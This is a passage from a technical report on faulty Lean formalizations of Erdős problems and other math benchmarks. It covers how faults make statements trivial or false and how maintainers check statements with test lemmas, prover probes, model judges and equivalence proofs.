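  ∀ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
```

The wrong version fails at N = 1, where A = B = {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Excluding N = 1 would not be enough, because at N = 4 each set needs only two members, and the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} have the sums 3, 5 and 7, all prime. Number theorists read a question like this as being about large N. The symbol `∀ᶠ` with `Filter.atTop` makes this explicit by requiring the claim to hold for all N beyond some point. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the fault as an implicit convention because Green did not need to explain this to his readers.

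Erdős Problem 128 depends on one missing word. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #128*, a copy of the erdosproblems.com entry, gives the corrected text. It takes a graph G with n vertices in which every induced subgraph on at least ⌊n/2⌋ vertices has more than n²/50 edges, and asks whether G must contain a triangle. An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the vertices one has chosen. An ordinary subgraph may discard edges. The website originally had only "subgraph". One can write the two readings of the condition in Lean like this:

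```lean
-- any subgraph
∀ H : G.Subgraph, Fintype.card V / 2 ≤ H.verts.ncard →
  (Fintype.card V : ℝ) ^ 2 / 50 < H.edgeSet.ncard
-- induced subgraphs only
∀ S : Set V, Fintype.card V / 2 ≤ S.ncard →
  (Fintype.card V : ℝ) ^ 2 / 50 < (G.induce S).edgeSet.ncard
```

The division by 2 rounds down, which is correct here because the problem has ⌊n/2⌋. If H can be any subgraph, it could have all the vertices and none of the edges. The condition requires H to have more than n²/50 edges, so no graph G satisfies it. The claim that every such G contains a triangle is then vacuously true and can be proved in a few lines. If H must be an induced subgraph, the problem is hard. The strongest general result in the entry, by Razborov, needs 27n²/1024 edges, about a third more than the n²/50 that Erdős and Rousseau asked for.

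*Forcing triangles with local edge densities* avoids this ambiguity by describing related results in terms of sets of vertices and the number of edges each set "spans", so the reader doesn't have to decide which edges to count.

This fault could fit more than one type. *Formal Conjectures* calls it an implicit convention, because the problem is so obviously trivial without "induced" that an expert would supply the word. It adds that the fault could also be called a reporting error, since Erdős's 1993 paper does say "induced". The same Lean statement also had a misplaced quantifier and a wrong inequality, which both count as misrepresentation. The totals for the six types therefore depend somewhat on the judgement of whoever sorted the cases.

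Erdős Problem 918 is a clearer reporting error. It involves infinite sizes: ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two. Is there a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀? Erdős and Hajnal asked this in 1968. When Erdős repeated the question in a paper of 1969, the words "at most" were missing, and an internal draft of the Lean version followed that wording:

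```lean
-- wrong
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀
-- corrected
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀
```

No graph can satisfy the first condition, which requires every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices to have chromatic number ℵ₀. If a graph did, any ℵ₁ of its vertices could be properly coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour would then occur on ℵ₁ of those vertices, because a union of ℵ₀ countable sets is countable. No two vertices of that colour are neighbours, so they would form an induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices with chromatic number 1, not ℵ₀.

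AlphaProof found that this version was trivial. *Open-access mathematical research insights* records that a commenter on the Erdős problems website had already noticed the same for subgraphs in general, an even easier case because one can delete all the edges. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* now calls the equals sign a "likely typo" and includes versions for induced subgraphs and for all subgraphs. With "at most" in place of the equals sign, the two versions are equivalent, because deleting edges never increases the number of colours a graph needs. The word "induced" therefore makes no difference to the corrected problem, although Problem 128 is trivial without it.

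The single case that *Formal Conjectures* counts as a mathematical error is Erdős Problem 728, whose prose lacked conditions needed to make it non-trivial.

### What a fault does to the problem

To readers of a benchmark result, a fault's effect matters more than its type, because the effect determines what a proof or disproof of the formal statement implies about the intended problem.

| The formal statement is | A proof shows | A disproof shows | Example |
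|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially true | Nothing about the intended problem | Cannot occur | Problem 128 with any subgraph |
| Easily false | Cannot occur | Nothing about the intended problem | Green's problem for every N |
| Weaker than intended | Only part of the claim | The intended claim is false | An added hypothesis |
| Stronger than intended | The intended claim is true | Possibly nothing about the intended claim | An omitted hypothesis |
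| Impossible to settle in the required format | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Problem 274 with G before the colon |
| A different problem of similar difficulty | A result about another problem | A result about another problem | A small change in a definition |

If a formalizer mistypes the exponent 0.49 in Green's problem as 0.94, the formal statement covers only very large sets and is weaker than the original. A proof would leave the question open for smaller sets, but a disproof would also disprove the original. If the last digit is dropped and the exponent becomes 0.4, the statement covers more sets and is stronger. A proof would settle Green's question, but a disproof might use sets smaller than the original problem allows.

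A fault in a claim of the form "if H, then C" weakens the claim if it makes H harder to satisfy, and strengthens it, often until it is false, if it makes C harder to satisfy. In the extreme case of weakening, nothing satisfies H and the claim is vacuous. The faulty definition of polynomial growth weakens one direction of Gromov's theorem, where polynomial growth is the hypothesis, and strengthens the other, where it is the conclusion.

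*Formal Conjectures* does not count effects by type, but its examples suggest some tendencies. Semantic faults often appear at a boundary value, such as 0 or a coefficient beyond the degree, and one such value may be enough to settle the statement as true or false. Omitted hypotheses and implicit conventions usually leave unwanted cases in the statement, so they tend to make it false. Problem 128 is an exception because the missing word was in the hypothesis, and without it the condition was impossible to meet. Misplaced quantifiers can make a statement false, as in Problem 944, or impossible to settle, as in Problem 274. The reporting and mathematical errors in the examples made the question trivial as written.

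An unintended extra hypothesis weakens a statement. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 had one when the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI prover. Aristotle's proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it.

Some departures from the usual conventions have no effect. A number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it. The collection's Lean definition also counts 0 and 1 as powerful, because the list of prime factors it uses is empty for both. Erdős Problem 364 asks about three consecutive powerful numbers. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) explains that the convention is harmless there because 2 is not powerful, so no such triple can begin at 0 or 1. In a question about pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, the same definition would add the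 pair 0 and 1.

The published examples probably exaggerate how often a fault makes a problem trivial, because trivial problems attract attention. An audit of 100 non-open statements from the collection's first frozen benchmark is less selective. The auditors used fixes already made in the repository, along with manual and model-assisted checks, and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard as intended. Four were unprovable as stated, so no prover can score above 96%. Only three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The total of 14 is a lower bound. Half the sample was test lemmas, general lemmas and textbook results, so the proportions may not carry over to open problems.

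If two statements in a hundred were faulty and trivial to prove, they would matter more in a set of open problems than in a set of solved ones. The best systems prove about two-thirds of the solved set, so two undeserved points change the result very little. The first modest runs on the corresponding open set proved nothing, so a later system that proved only the two faulty statements would seem to have made two discoveries.

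When an omitted hypothesis makes a formal statement easy to disprove, the effect on scores depends on the scoring rule. If a benchmark accepts only proofs, the statement is impossible to prove, which lowers the highest possible score, but if it also accepts disproofs, a prover can earn an easy point by disproving the statement. Benchmarks of open problems need to accept disproofs, so omitted hypotheses can inflate their scores.

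### Repairing Erdős Problem 978

Sometimes a formalizer cannot write a sound statement because the prose version of the problem is unsound. Erdős Problem 978 took several attempts to formalize, and these led to a better wording of the question in prose.

Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #978* preserves the problem's text as it stood in January 2026. Let f be an irreducible polynomial with integer coefficients, a positive leading coefficient and degree k > 2, where k is not a power of 2. The general question is whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime to the power k−2 divides f(n). The next question, introduced by "In particular", is whether n⁴ + 2 takes infinitely many squarefree values. But 4 is a power of 2, so the general question excluded this case. The Lean file states the question about n⁴ + 2 separately.

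The exclusion of powers of 2 came from an older result about (k−1)-power-free values. Erdős proved in 1953 that there are infinitely many of these, except possibly when the degree is a power of 2. The following polynomial of degree 4 shows what can go wrong:

n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 8.

The product of four consecutive integers is a multiple of 24, so every value of the polynomial is a multiple of 8 = 2³, and none is 3-power-free.

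The entry also seems to misreport this result. It describes the exceptional case as k = 2^l, with 2^(l−1) dividing every value. For k = 4 that would mean only that every value is even, which doesn't stop a value from being 3-power-free. Erdös (1953), in *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials*, used l for the degree of the polynomial, which makes the exponent l − 1 correct. The exponent was probably copied without adjusting for the new meaning of l.

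By March 2026 the open question had the following Lean form, slightly simplified here from Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*:

```lean
∀ {f : Polynomial ℤ}, Irreducible f → f.natDegree > 2 →
  (¬∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, (p : ℤ) ^ (f.natDegree - 1) ∣ f.eval (n : ℤ)) →
  {n : ℕ | Powerfree (f.natDegree - 2) (f.eval (n : ℤ))}.Infinite
```

The formalizer had added a condition missing from the prose, that no fixed prime power divides every value of f, but the statement still covered degree 3, where it is trivially false. The last two lines also did not match, because the condition had the exponent k − 1, which suits the older question about (k−1)-power-free values, while the conclusion needed k − 2.

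A version from May 2026 on Google DeepMind's page required the degree to be greater than 3 and not a power of 2, but it kept the wrong exponent. This polynomial of degree 5 refutes it:

n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 120, so 8 = 2³ again divides every value of the polynomial. Since k − 2 = 3, no value is (k−2)-power-free. Yet the polynomial is irreducible, and it satisfies the condition with k − 1 = 4 because its value at n = 0 is 8, which is not divisible by the fourth power of any prime.

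Browning proved that the answer is yes for degree 9 and above, and the formal version of this theorem had the same exponent. The resulting weaker condition makes the claim false. Adding a suitable odd multiple of 128 to a product of nine consecutive integers gives a counterexample of degree 9. A prover asked to formalize Browning's proof could never have succeeded, but a disproof would have pointed to the exponent as the error.

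The revised prose in *Formal Conjectures* has the same limits on the degree as the May version, but its condition on prime powers has the right exponent, k − 2. Specialists had long included such a condition. Nair (1976), in *Power free values of polynomials*, assumes that the polynomial has no fixed power divisor of the relevant kind. Lapkova (2015), in *On the k-free values of the polynomial xy^k + C*, states the general conjecture that an irreducible polynomial with no fixed k-th power prime divisor takes infinitely many k-free values, where k is now any exponent from 2 upwards.

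Lapkova's conjecture doesn't exclude any degrees. With the right exponent, the condition on prime powers rules out the bad polynomials by itself, so Problem 978's exclusion of degrees that are powers of 2 only narrows the question. Browning's theorem covers degree 9 and above, so on the results listed in the entry, the revised question remains open only for degrees 5, 6 and 7, and a proof of it would not cover n⁴ + 2.

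## Checking a statement before provers attempt it

A wrong exponent stayed in the public Lean version of Problem 978 from March 2026 until at least May, and any prover that attempted it during that time was working on the wrong problem. To prevent this, maintainers check each statement in advance by reading it against its source, proving easy facts about its definitions, running a prover on it, and comparing it automatically with the prose or a second formal version.

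### Human review

Google DeepMind asks contributors to open an issue describing the planned statement, write the statement, confirm that the whole project still compiles, and submit a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect). A human reviewer must then approve the pull request.

Johan Commelin, Kevin Buzzard, Oliver Nash, Bhavik Mehta, Floris van Doorn and Jason Rute audited the general setup and the initial problems before the release in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* calls this audit independent, although it also credits Mehta with early ideas about the project's scope. Statements added since then have gone through the ordinary review, and mathematicians who use the collection occasionally audit parts of it.

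A reviewer who knows the field is best placed to catch errors in the source, because the other checks mostly assume that the printed problem is correct. Reviewers are less reliable on the details of Lean. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), three blinded reviewers graded Lean translations of textbook statements. One statement was that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal hypotheses but does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

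Human-written statements can also be unfaithful. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 38.5% of those in ProofNet. In the DeepMind collection's first frozen sample of 100 non-open statements, at least 14 were unfaithful despite mandatory review.

### Test lemmas

A test lemma is an easily proved fact that must hold for any correct version of a definition. If a contributor can't prove it, or can disprove it, the definition is probably wrong.

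Take the faulty definition of polynomial growth, which failed at n = 0 and therefore excluded every infinite group. Here are three possible test lemmas for it:

```lean
theorem growth_two : HasPolynomialGrowth (Multiplicative (ZMod 2)) := by
  sorry
theorem growth_int : HasPolynomialGrowth (Multiplicative ℤ) := by
  sorry
theorem growth_free : ¬ HasPolynomialGrowth (FreeGroup Bool) := by
  sorry
```

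The three lemmas concern a group with two elements, the integers under addition, and the free group on two generators, which grows exponentially. All three hold under the intended definition. Under the faulty one, the lemma about the integers fails, but the lemma about the two-element group still holds because that group is finite, and the lemma about the free group still holds because no infinite group satisfies the definition. A contributor who tested only the smallest group and one obvious non-example would have missed the error.

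The tests should therefore include an example that satisfies the definition for a non-trivial reason, as well as non-examples and boundary values. These tests usually take little effort, since Lean's `decide` tactic can automatically prove the many that need only a finite calculation.

The DeepMind collection has 2,144 test statements and 608 supporting statements about new definitions, which together make up 36.4% of the repository. About 98% of them have a complete proof in the repository. Counting textbook results as well, the integer sequences have 1,455 such statements for 345 research problems, or about four per problem, while the Erdős problems have 654 for 2,770, or about one for every four problems. The ratios differ partly because each sequence needs its own definition, whereas many Erdős problems use only Mathlib's.

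As the example of Sun's conjecture showed, passing every test says little about the claim that uses the definition.

### Probing with a prover

Running a prover on the formal statement alone can reveal some faults. Before accepting a statement P, a maintainer can give a prover a small budget to prove P, to prove ¬P, and to derive a contradiction from P's hypotheses. If the hypotheses contradict each other, P is vacuously true. If the prover quickly proves P or ¬P for a problem that specialists have studied for decades, the formal statement is probably wrong.

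AlphaProof runs regularly on the collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations", such as the one in the draft of Problem 918.

Erdős Problem 728 shows how a probe could lead to the repair of a faulty statement. The problem is to find numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! even though a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. The early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* required a solution for every pair of positive real numbers ε and C, with n ≥ 1, a > εn, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n.

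This version has a very short proof. Let n = 1, pick a whole number k larger than ε, and let a = k + 1 and b = k. Then n!·(a + b − n)! is (2k)!, and (2k)!/(k!·(k + 1)!) is a Catalan number, which is always whole, so the divisibility condition holds. Since log 1 = 0, the last condition only requires 2k + 1 to be greater than 1.

A maintainer reading this proof would see that it depends on log n being 0, and might respond by requiring n to be large. A second probe could then find another easy proof for every ε below 1. With a = b = n, both sides of the divisibility condition are n!·n!, and 2n exceeds n + C log n once n is large enough. Here a + b − n equals n, but the problem was meant to be about values comparable to log n, and the prose had left out the upper bound. The corrected version covers only sufficiently small positive ε. It also adds a second constant C′, which can be any number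 greater than C, and requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n. This upper bound excludes n = 1, because a + b would have to be less than 1. Setting b = n no longer gives a proof either. The divisibility condition still holds automatically, but a has to lie between εn and C′ log n, which is impossible when C′ is no larger than ε, and the statement has to hold for those values of C′ too. The probes only show that something is wrong, so someone who knows the problem has to decide which condition its author meant to include.

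A quick success is stronger evidence of a fault when the intended problem is harder. Suppose 5% of new statements have a fault that makes them easy, and the prover always finds the fault quickly. If the prover also quickly settles 1% of the sound statements, about 84% of its quick successes will be due to faults. If it quickly settles 20% of the sound statements, the figure falls to 21%. The first case resembles a list of famous problems, and the second resembles a set of neglected conjectures about integer sequences, of which current models solve a large share.

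A probe that finds no fault in a statement proves much less than one that does. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing Lean statements that runs probes that need little compute, using nine automatic tactics and a random search for counterexamples. The team tested it on 1,527 labelled statements, mostly translations of textbook exercises. The tool found a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses for 47 of them, of which 45 were labelled unfaithful. The other two are false at n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. But the 45 were only about 5% of all the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent but did not express the intended problem.

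Stronger provers also miss faults. AlphaProof made ten attempts at each of the 100 statements in the first frozen sample of non-open problems, with up to 16,000 search simulations per attempt. It refuted none of them, including the 14 that the later audit found unfaithful. A prover's failure on an open problem doesn't reveal a fault either, because we would expect it to fail even if the statement were correct.

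Che and colleagues' tool also drops hypotheses one at a time to test whether each is needed. For example, n − m + m = n holds for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without that hypothesis, n = 0 and m = 1 is a counterexample, because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers. For a proved theorem, the tool can also check whether a hypothesis is unnecessary by rerunning the proof without it. An open problem has no proof, so an unnecessary hypothesis is harder to detect.

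### Comparing the statement with the prose

Many mistranslations produce a statement that is neither easy to prove nor easy to refute, so finding them requires comparing the statement with the original prose. Language models can do this in bulk. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a sample of 59 translations, all by the prover Aristotle, this rule agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 54.

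The figure of 54 out of 59 overstates how well the judges did, because six of the translations did not compile and needed no judgment. Of the 53 that compiled, the human majority considered six unfaithful, and the two judges accepted two of these six. They also rejected three of the 47 faithful ones. Six cases are too few to estimate the chance of catching a bad statement, but the two misses suggest it may be lower than 54 out of 59.

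Judges also seem to do worse on advanced mathematics. Che and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B as a judge, and their totals imply that it missed about 13% of the unfaithful statements and rejected about 20% of the faithful ones. Only 40 of its 78 objections to graduate-level statements were right. Judges can also miss small changes. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made local edits that changed the meaning of statements, and LeanScorer, a scorer based on a language model, accepted 42% of the edited statements.

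As translators improve, a growing share of a judge's rejections will be mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of unfaithful statements and 10% of faithful ones. In a batch of 1,000 with 300 unfaithful statements, it rejects 340, and 79% of those rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 108, and 8% of those rejections are correct. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had compiled, and a second review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. Models also carried out that review, and one of them, Opus 5.5, was judging its own work. However, in nine cases GPT-5.2 had graded two translations of the same statement differently and Lean proved them equivalent, so at least some of its grades were inconsistent.

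A single verdict on the whole statement is also hard to act on. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) points out that filters that give such a verdict decide whether to keep a statement but do not identify which part is wrong. A judge that compares each hypothesis and the conclusion separately is more useful to a maintainer.

Back-translation is an indirect version of the same check. One model translates the Lean statement back into prose without seeing the original, and another compares the two prose versions. The added translation step can fail. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), human experts rated 72% of a model's 60 sampled translations from Lean into prose as successful. The developers of the translator Herald evaluated it by back-translation, but *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a manual check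 found 67% of the translations accurate, far below the automatic figure.

Back-translation can also hide a fault. The Lean equation for the Erdős–Straus conjecture looks exactly like the original even when its division rounds down. A model could easily translate this faulty version back into the correct conjecture, and the comparison would show no difference.

### Comparing two formal statements

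If a second formalization exists, Lean can compare it with the first without using the original prose problem. The basic method is to prove that each statement implies the other. BEq, a widely used measure, restricts the tactics that a prover may use in these proofs. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced BEq's language model with a fixed series of tactics to make BEq+.

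The restrictions are necessary because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. Yu and colleagues give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both now have Lean proofs, so a prover can show that each implies the other without using the assumption. On unrelated pairs like this, BEq+ wrongly reported a match 94% to 96% of the time. Their method compares hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions, and it accepted none of these pairs. If it can prove neither a match nor a mismatch, it reports the comparison as inconclusive.

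Stronger provers are more likely to prove two statements equivalent even when their meanings differ. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (*SemantEq*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both implications for 104 pairs of statements that were not equivalent in meaning. It succeeded on 43 pairs under one of four prompts and 45 under another. They therefore wrote a program that inspects the finished proof and allows only certain steps, such as logical rearrangement and rewriting with equations from Mathlib. It rejected all 104 pairs. A related program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for proofs that use only allowed steps, without a language model, and takes a median of two seconds per pair.

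On ordinary translations, these measures rarely accept a bad statement but reject many good ones:

| Check | Tested on | Unfaithful accepted | Faithful rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 compiled translations | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 | Zhang and colleagues |
| LeanScorer | The same 53 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 47 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1,487 statements | About 13% | About 20% | Che and colleagues |
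| BEq+ | 1,303 pairs | 8 of 832 | 241 of 471 | Li and colleagues |
| SemantEq-Eval | The same 1,303 | 0 of 832 | 229 of 471 | Li and colleagues |

The original BEq was even stricter. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that on ProofNet, BEq accepted none of 44 unfaithful translations and only 8 of 49 faithful ones. With any of these measures, failing to find a proof that two statements are equivalent does not show that they differ.

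The figures for BEq+ and SemantEq-Eval use the published human labels. Li and colleagues reviewed the 471 pairs labelled "equivalent" and changed the label on 102 of them. With the revised labels, the share of equivalent pairs that SemantEq-Eval finds rises from 51% to 66%. The failure of their own programs to certify a pair prompted 88 of the 102 changes, so 51% is the safer figure to quote, even though people made every final decision.

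For open conjectures, plain logical equivalence is more useful than these tests suggest. If nobody can prove or refute either version, a proof that one implies the other must use its assumption. The proof may also use a deep theorem, which would make it poor evidence about translation quality, but a solution to either version would still solve the other. Checking equivalence helps only if neither version is trivial, so the probes should come first. If two faulty statements are both easy to prove, they are equivalent even when their faults are unrelated.

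### Why two translations can agree and both be wrong

If two translators each misread 10% of statements independently, both will misread the same statement only 1% of the time. Models with similar training don't err independently, since they may share a false belief about a Mathlib definition. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding Gemini as a second judge changed few verdicts. The researchers warn that such agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

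Even unrelated models will produce equivalent wrong statements if the informal problem is worded wrongly. For example, two literal translations of the original text of Problem 728 would both omit the upper bound, and Lean could prove them equivalent. Li and colleagues note that a candidate also passes their test if it copies a mistake from its reference.

A second translation is more informative if it starts from a different source. For Problem 918, one translator using the 1968 paper and another using the 1969 paper would have produced statements that differed in exactly the faulty condition. It also helps if a person writes one translation, or if the two translators have to build their definitions differently.

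### When a definition changes after review

A statement's meaning can change after review without anyone editing the statement, if someone changes a definition it uses. Che and colleagues' tool records a fingerprint of the reviewed statement and of every definition it depends on within the project, and requires a new review if any of them changes. They tested this on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files, which contained 12,898 theorems. The changes affected 118 theorems, and comparing only the statements' text would have missed 78 of them. The tool also discards every review when a project moves to a new version of Mathlib, which is safe but impractical for a large collection that upgrades regularly.

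### A sequence for one conjecture and for 500

For a single conjecture, a sensible order is:

1. Find the earliest source, and settle with someone who knows the problem which version is intended and which trivial cases it excludes.
2. Write the definitions and prove test lemmas for each new one, including an example that satisfies it for a non-trivial reason.
3. Give a prover a small budget to prove the statement, refute it, and find a contradiction in its hypotheses. Read any proof it finds.
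4. Obtain a second formalization, preferably from another source, and try to prove the two equivalent. Ask a model to compare each hypothesis and the conclusion with the prose.
5. Have an expert who reads Lean compare the final statement with the original source, with the results of the earlier steps at hand.

Checking takes little machine time. Che and colleagues' quick probes take about 0.3 seconds each, and an AlphaProof attempt with 1,000 simulations takes about three minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Human time is harder to estimate because accounts of these reviews generally give the number of statements but not the hours spent. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each statement in a familiar field, reading 500 statements once takes 250 hours.

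For a batch that size, the machine checks should come first. Test lemmas, probes and a static checker can run on all 500 statements. The static checker scans the code for known traps, such as division that rounds down. One AlphaProof attempt at each of the 500 would take about 25 TPU-hours. A model judge can then sort the statements for human reading. Suppose 50 of the 500 are unfaithful and the judge has the error rates implied for Qwen3.5-122B. It would reject about 44 of the 50, along with about 89 faithful statements. Reading these 133 statements would take about 66 hours. On research-level problems the judge would probably make more mistakes of both kinds, so this estimate is optimistic.

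The reviewers should also read a random sample of the statements that the judge accepted. Reading 60 takes another 30 hours, for a total of about 96. If they find no fault in those 60, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted statements are unfaithful. In this example, about six of the 367 accepted statements would be unfaithful, and a sample of 60 would miss most of them. The maintainers should therefore mark which statements a person has read, and read any unread statement as soon as a prover appears to have settled it.

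## What audits of released benchmarks have found

Checks before release miss some faults, so several groups have audited benchmarks already in use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five of these benchmarks. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their sources by hand. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection re-examined the 100 statements in its first frozen subset of non-open problems.

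### What a program can find without reading the prose

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 published variants of five benchmarks, with 10,318 statements in all. The benchmarks are miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH (5,560 problems, from olympiads to undergraduate courses), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials).

Their checkers are Lean programs that inspect a statement's code. When a checker finds a division a / b, it sets up the goal b ≠ 0 and tries to prove it from the hypotheses with three standard tactics. A hypothesis such as 0 < b is enough. If all three tactics fail, the checker issues a warning, because b might be 0 and Lean would then evaluate a / b to 0. Other checkers treat subtraction of natural numbers, square roots and logarithms in the same way.

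In one FormalMATH problem, subtraction on natural numbers makes the formal statement false. For positive integers a and b, let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5. The problem claims that M is a proper subset of N, which is true because N contains every element of M and also contains 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. N then contains neither 1 nor 2, but M still contains 2, so M is no longer a subset of N.

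Two more checkers try to prove that a statement is flawed. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and the other tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. A third checker reports any axiom that a benchmark file declares, since a prover could cite the axiom instead of proving the statement.

The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with machine-checkable certificates. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report this second figure as 399, but their counts for the 13 variants add up to 398. Half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench. Such an axiom is a serious flaw in a test, but it does not show that the statement is false or vacuous. The other 199 include 79 counterexamples.

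Neither total is an error rate, because one statement can trigger several checkers and the variants overlap. For example, the counts include one set of corrected miniF2F statements twice, because two groups distribute it with different training and test splits. Many warnings are also harmless, because the guard is somewhere the tactics do not look, such as in the definition of a type of positive numbers. An early Lean 4 port of miniF2F by Kaiyu Yang had 79 findings, 13 of them confirmed by certificates. His current version has 135, only 6 of them confirmed.

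Language models can filter out some false alarms, but not very reliably. On 55 ProverBench warnings that people had labelled, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 81.8%. According to the published breakdown, 42 of the 55 warnings were real, so keeping every warning would have been right 76% of the time. GPT-5.2 also dismissed seven of the 42 real warnings. When the team applied it to all of ProverBench, it cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277, and a manual check found that every known real hazard remained. That finding is hard to reconcile with the seven it dismissed in the labelled set.

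The team also tested whether models can find mismatches between a formal statement and its prose version. For each of 92 problems, many with known errors, a model had to say whether each of six kinds of error was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real, and its overall accuracy was 68%. The published figures imply that an error was present in only about 80 of the 552 cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have been about 85% accurate without finding any errors. A model that performs like Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore useful for choosing which statements people should read, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend, but not for deciding which ones are wrong.

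An early CombiBench statement contains a fault that is easy to overlook even when reading the prose beside it. The problem, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word W in two letters whose minimal period N is greater than 2^n. These are the hypotheses about N, with a corrected form of the last one:

```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
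(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')              -- wrong
(hW' : ∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬Function.Periodic W N') -- corrected
```

CombiBench's formal statement of an olympiad problem wrongly excluded every period of a word W smaller than N, including 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word, and no W could satisfy the hypotheses. A model used this contradiction to "prove" the problem in about a dozen lines. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

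Auditors can also misjudge the effect of a fault. One ProofNet exercise, from Axler's linear algebra textbook, is to prove that for any linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V, some subspace U meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the same image under T as V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result can fail without it, but it remains true. By the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace of V has a complement, and any complement of the null space will serve as U. The formal theorem is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it also proves the exercise.

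### What people found by comparing statements with their sources

Ospanov and colleagues classified 16 of miniF2F's 488 formal statements as unprovable, 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, together 38% of the benchmark. They changed more than 300 of the Lean statements in all and corrected the prose where it was incomplete or gave a wrong answer.

One of the unprovable statements concerns a real number r with r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and claims that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. In school mathematics the cube root of a negative number is negative, so r has to be positive and the claim holds. Mathlib defines real powers differently, so for negative r, r^(1/3) is half the cube root of |r|, which is positive. Some negative numbers therefore satisfy the condition, but for them r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

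One simplified statement, from a 1990 American competition, asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The formalizer added the hypothesis that no denominator is zero, which spares the prover three small steps. Many mathematicians would consider this implicit in the question, so the count of 88 depends partly on how strictly one reads the problems. The excessively simplified statements are less debatable. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curves y = x² and x + y = 1 meet. The Lean version replaced the plane and the curves with four real numbers and four equations, so much of the problem was solved before the prover started.

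Ospanov and colleagues published two corrected versions of miniF2F. In miniF2F-v2s, the prose and the formal statement match, and both give the answer where there is one. In miniF2F-v2c, problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the American Mathematics Competitions keep their original wording, so a solver may have to find the answer or choose it from a list. A solver can answer some v2c statements by restating the question, which is also a weakness of open questions that ask for a value.

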